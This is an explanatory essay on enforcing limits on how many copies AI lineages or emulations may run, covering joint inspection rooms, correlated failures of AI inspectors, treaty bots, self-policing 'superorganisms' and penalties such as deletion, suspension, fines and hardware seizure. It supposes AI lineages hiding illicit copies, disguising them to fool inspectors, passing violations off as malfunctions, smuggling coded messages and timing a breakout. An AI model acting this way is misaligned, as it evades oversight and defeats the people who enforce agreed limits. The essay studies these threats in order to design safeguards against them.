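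In the draft design for rival states that Cankaya describes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, the inspected party, the inspecting party and a third party each put their own computers in a sealed room at the site, so they don't need a machine that everyone trusts. All the computers receive the same evidence, and no verdict leaves the room unless they agree on it. Cankaya notes that researchers in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. According to *If you can't trust, then verify*, which explains the same design, each side feared that the other's spies would tamper with shared chips but felt safe enough trusting its own.

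In the example, inspectors belonging to Ada, Ben and Cy would all examine the evidence from Ada's site. Ada's inspector could always find her innocent, but any disagreement between inspectors would start an investigation, so this would only gain her time. Suppose Ben's inspector misses 20% of disguised copies and Cy's misses 50%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 10% of the copies. If the two inspectors run on the same AI model, the same disguises may fool them both, and the share that both miss could be as high as 20%. A reader's comment on *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches* warns of shared failures like this in any set of tools built on one class of models.

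Honest lineages will sometimes set off alarms too. An inspector that wrongly flags one check in 1,000 has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 1,000 checks. Cankaya warns that a cheat could pass off a real violation as a malfunction, while treating every malfunction as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. The parties would need to agree in advance how to investigate an anomaly, with each step requiring more disclosure. Those steps take time, during which a cheating lineage could keep doubling its hidden copies.

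If the investigation confirms that Ada cheated, Ben and Cy have to punish her, and a treaty bot could commit them to doing so, which states find very hard. Barrett's punishers were tempted to forgive a cheat because punishing hurt them too. The three lineages could each deposit money with a treaty bot and program it to pay out a cheat's deposit after a confirmed breach, whatever the others then preferred. The threat would be believable because Ada could not avoid the penalty by talking Ben and Cy out of it. But this works only if none of the three can call off the bot, so they also could not stop it from acting on a mistaken verdict.

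### Copies that police themselves

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that each state build its agents to obey it except when an order would break a designated treaty. Ada's copies would similarly refuse to start a 451st, so nobody else would have to stop her. This might also reassure Cy, who may fear that Ada will stop making promised payments once she is far ahead. But Ada could start an unrestrained population from a single stored copy that lacked the restriction, so the others would still have to inspect her machines.

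A lineage might also limit its own copying out of loyalty. Shulman calls self-sacrificing groups of emulations superorganisms. Because their members share stable values, they could refrain from copying when more copies would lower the group's income, even without courts. To keep those values from drifting, the group would thoroughly test a saved state, run copies of it for a short time, and then replace them with fresh ones. A superorganism might rarely have an illicit copy to destroy, unlike honeybee workers, which have to destroy one another's eggs.

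Shulman suggests that superorganisms inspect one another using joint teams, with copies from every lineage. Each member could raise the alarm independently, and all messages would be short and public so that nobody could smuggle out secrets in code. The team would regularly return to an earlier saved state to erase any secrets it had picked up. It would also lose its experience, so a disguise that had fooled it once would probably fool it again. The parties would also have to decide whether inspectors count towards the cap. Shulman imagines that a government might run one enforcement copy for every resident, which would double the number of running copies.

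The same loyalty makes a group hard to punish. Shulman describes two powers, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack but certain to lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Individuals who value their own survival would find that prospect terrible, but a superorganism could regard it as no worse than everyday deletion, provided it could build new hardware afterwards. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think the law may have to aim its sanctions at the group's goals or at whoever created it. A lineage devoted to proving theorems would mind losing its computers for a year, even if it did not mind losing members. But obstructing a group's goals can also hurt bystanders, such as the patients of a lineage that runs a hospital.

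### What to do with an illegal copy

An illegal copy may be a person, so inspectors may not be justified in destroying it as they would an illegal missile. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. By that principle, an illegal copy matters as much as a legal one.

An illegal copy may also be innocent. A copy made just after its original decided to break the cap remembers making that decision, and Bostrom and Shulman think it might share responsibility, much as a person is responsible for what he did last year. But Ada could start her illegal copies from a file she saved before she thought of cheating. Those copies would not remember making the decision, and neither would copies that a pirate had stolen and started.

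The parties would have several ways to respond:

| Response | Deterrent force | Moral cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Weak if the lineage keeps its machines and a stored copy | Highest, and rises with the time the copy has lived |
| Suspension | Ends the gain but leaves past profits | Low if somebody will restart the copy, close to deletion if nobody will |
| Loss of political weight | Strong against copying for votes, otherwise slight | May create minds with fewer rights than their duplicates |
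| Fine on the lineage | Strong if the lineage has paid a deposit | Falls partly on copies that did nothing wrong |
| Seizure of hardware | Strong, because machines take time to replace | Low if somebody first saves the minds on them |

Deleting copies is a weak deterrent. A lineage that still has its machines and one stored copy could reload the rest within days. Even if it could only double its number of copies every month, it would need less than four months to recover from losing 90% of them.

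How wrong it is to delete a copy depends on how long it has been running. Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. Deleting a copy after an hour might therefore be no worse than making someone forget an hour. After a year, the copy has memories and friendships that no other copy shares. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that if dying young is a serious loss for someone who could have lived much longer, minds that have short lives but could live for a long time would have an especially strong claim to more time.

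Suspension means saving the copy's complete state and then stopping it. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing the most advanced present AI systems this way so that someone could revive them later, and suggest spending about 0.1% of the running budget on it. A suspended copy does not break a cap on running copies, but a promise to restart it means little without a date. The lineage could instead have its copies take turns. If it may run 100 copies and has 150, each could run two-thirds of the time. The lineage would gain no capacity and no copy would die, but the legal copies would lose a third of their running time. The parties would have to guard any stored copies closely, since anyone with access could secretly put them to work.

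Bostrom and Shulman think a society might justifiably limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if their moral status is equal, to reduce the incentive to make them. This would not discourage copying for labour or war. It could also leave a copy without a vote while its exact duplicate had one. If a lineage with 100 votes illegally grew from 100 copies to 150, all the copies could instead share the same 100 votes equally. Each would then have two-thirds of a vote, and none would have a lower political status than the others.

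Fines can deter even a superorganism, because they take resources it needs for its goals. In the earlier example of ten lineages, hidden copies brought their owner an extra 50 a month. If the other lineages have a 10% chance of catching the owner each month, it can expect to gain 500 before it is caught. The fine must therefore exceed 500, which an honest lineage earns in five months. If the monthly chance is only 2%, the fine must exceed 2,500, or more than two years' income. Few lineages could pay that once caught, so a deposit is needed. Some of the burden would fall on copies that had opposed the breach, though the parties could exempt any that reported it.

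Seizing hardware probably deters best, because a lineage can reload a mind much faster than it can replace a machine. The parties would have to save the minds on the machines before switching the machines off, or seizure would delete those minds. They should not keep the machines, since that would give them a motive to convict. Seizure, suspension and a fine would work well together, because they would remove the lineage's capacity and profit while preserving the copies. The parties have to do all of this before breakout.

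### The freedom to reproduce

Some people would object to these penalties because they reject the rule behind them. Bostrom and Shulman's three reasons for regulating reproduction are votes, welfare budgets and the welfare of the new minds. Human parents usually care about their children, but a company or a government may create minds for profit without caring about them, so Bostrom and Shulman want rules to prevent lives that would not be good enough. A cap on numbers doesn't prevent such lives by itself, since 100 copies can be as miserable as 1,000.

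Shulman and Bostrom concede that such restrictions would infringe reproductive liberty if a government imposed them on humans. They also hold that a mind's moral status does not depend on whether it runs on neurons or silicon, so a government would struggle to explain why a woman may have four children while an emulation of her may not make one copy. They answer that humans who could multiply as quickly as emulations would face the same rule. In their other paper, Bostrom and Shulman compare such limits to campaign finance laws, which limit the scope of a billionaire's freedom of speech without abolishing it.

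This answer justifies a limit on how fast digital minds copy themselves better than it justifies a fixed cap on their number. An emulation that wants one copy after 25 years reproduces no faster than many humans, yet a fixed cap would forbid it. A common limit of 2.8% growth a year, which lets any population double in 25 years, would treat humans and digital minds alike. Living standards would still fall if hardware grew more slowly than that.

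People also disagree about whether preventing a happy life is a loss. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the view that morality requires us to make existing people happy but not to create more happy people. On that view, the copies that a cap prevents lose nothing by never existing. But if additional good lives make the world better, a cap that prevents a million contented minds causes an enormous loss, unless crowding would have made their lives bad. Hanson's willing copies, who would rather exist on low wages than not exist, would probably argue that preventing their existence is a loss.

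### Whether shared enforcers are a central authority

If inspectors can enter every machine and a treaty bot can punish every party, the lineages may have created the central authority they wanted to avoid. Enforcers that decide who may reproduce would control a major feature of everyone's life, which is part of what defines a singleton. Bostrom adds that a singleton can contain many independent agents with their own goals, and that its inhabitants might barely notice it if it enforced only a few background conditions. The enforcers could therefore still be a singleton even if they regulated only copying. Shulman expected his joint teams, on a large enough scale, to produce a global singleton. He thought this could prevent ruinous competition, but that the same abilities could also support a permanent dictatorship.

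The opposing answer is that an enforcer is a ruler only if it can overrule the parties. An inspector that reports one word and forgets the rest cannot punish anyone, so the parties must still do that themselves. Even a team with some force of its own need not rule them. In the earlier example, Ben owned 50% of the compute, Ada 40% and Cy 10%. If strength is proportional to compute, Ada and Cy together can only match Ben. Now suppose each lineage gives 5% of its compute to a joint enforcement team. Ben then has 47.5%, while Ada, Cy and the team have 52.5% between them and can overpower him. The team has only 5% and could not compel even Cy, who has 9.5%. If each lineage gave 10% instead, the team would have 10% and Cy 9%, so the team could compel Cy without anyone's help.

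This second answer is convincing for a small team that the parties can dismiss. It is much less so for a treaty bot that they have deliberately made impossible to call off, even though such a bot best solves the problem of punishers who would rather forgive. Bostrom and Shulman note that treaty bots could enforce permanent agreements, and that copies of committed minds could uphold minority rights or a tyranny equally well. Permanence would be especially risky for a limit on compute, which the parties have to revise as software improves. They could set the bot to shut down on a fixed date unless they renewed it. That would keep them in charge, but a lineage planning a breakout would know exactly which date to prepare for.
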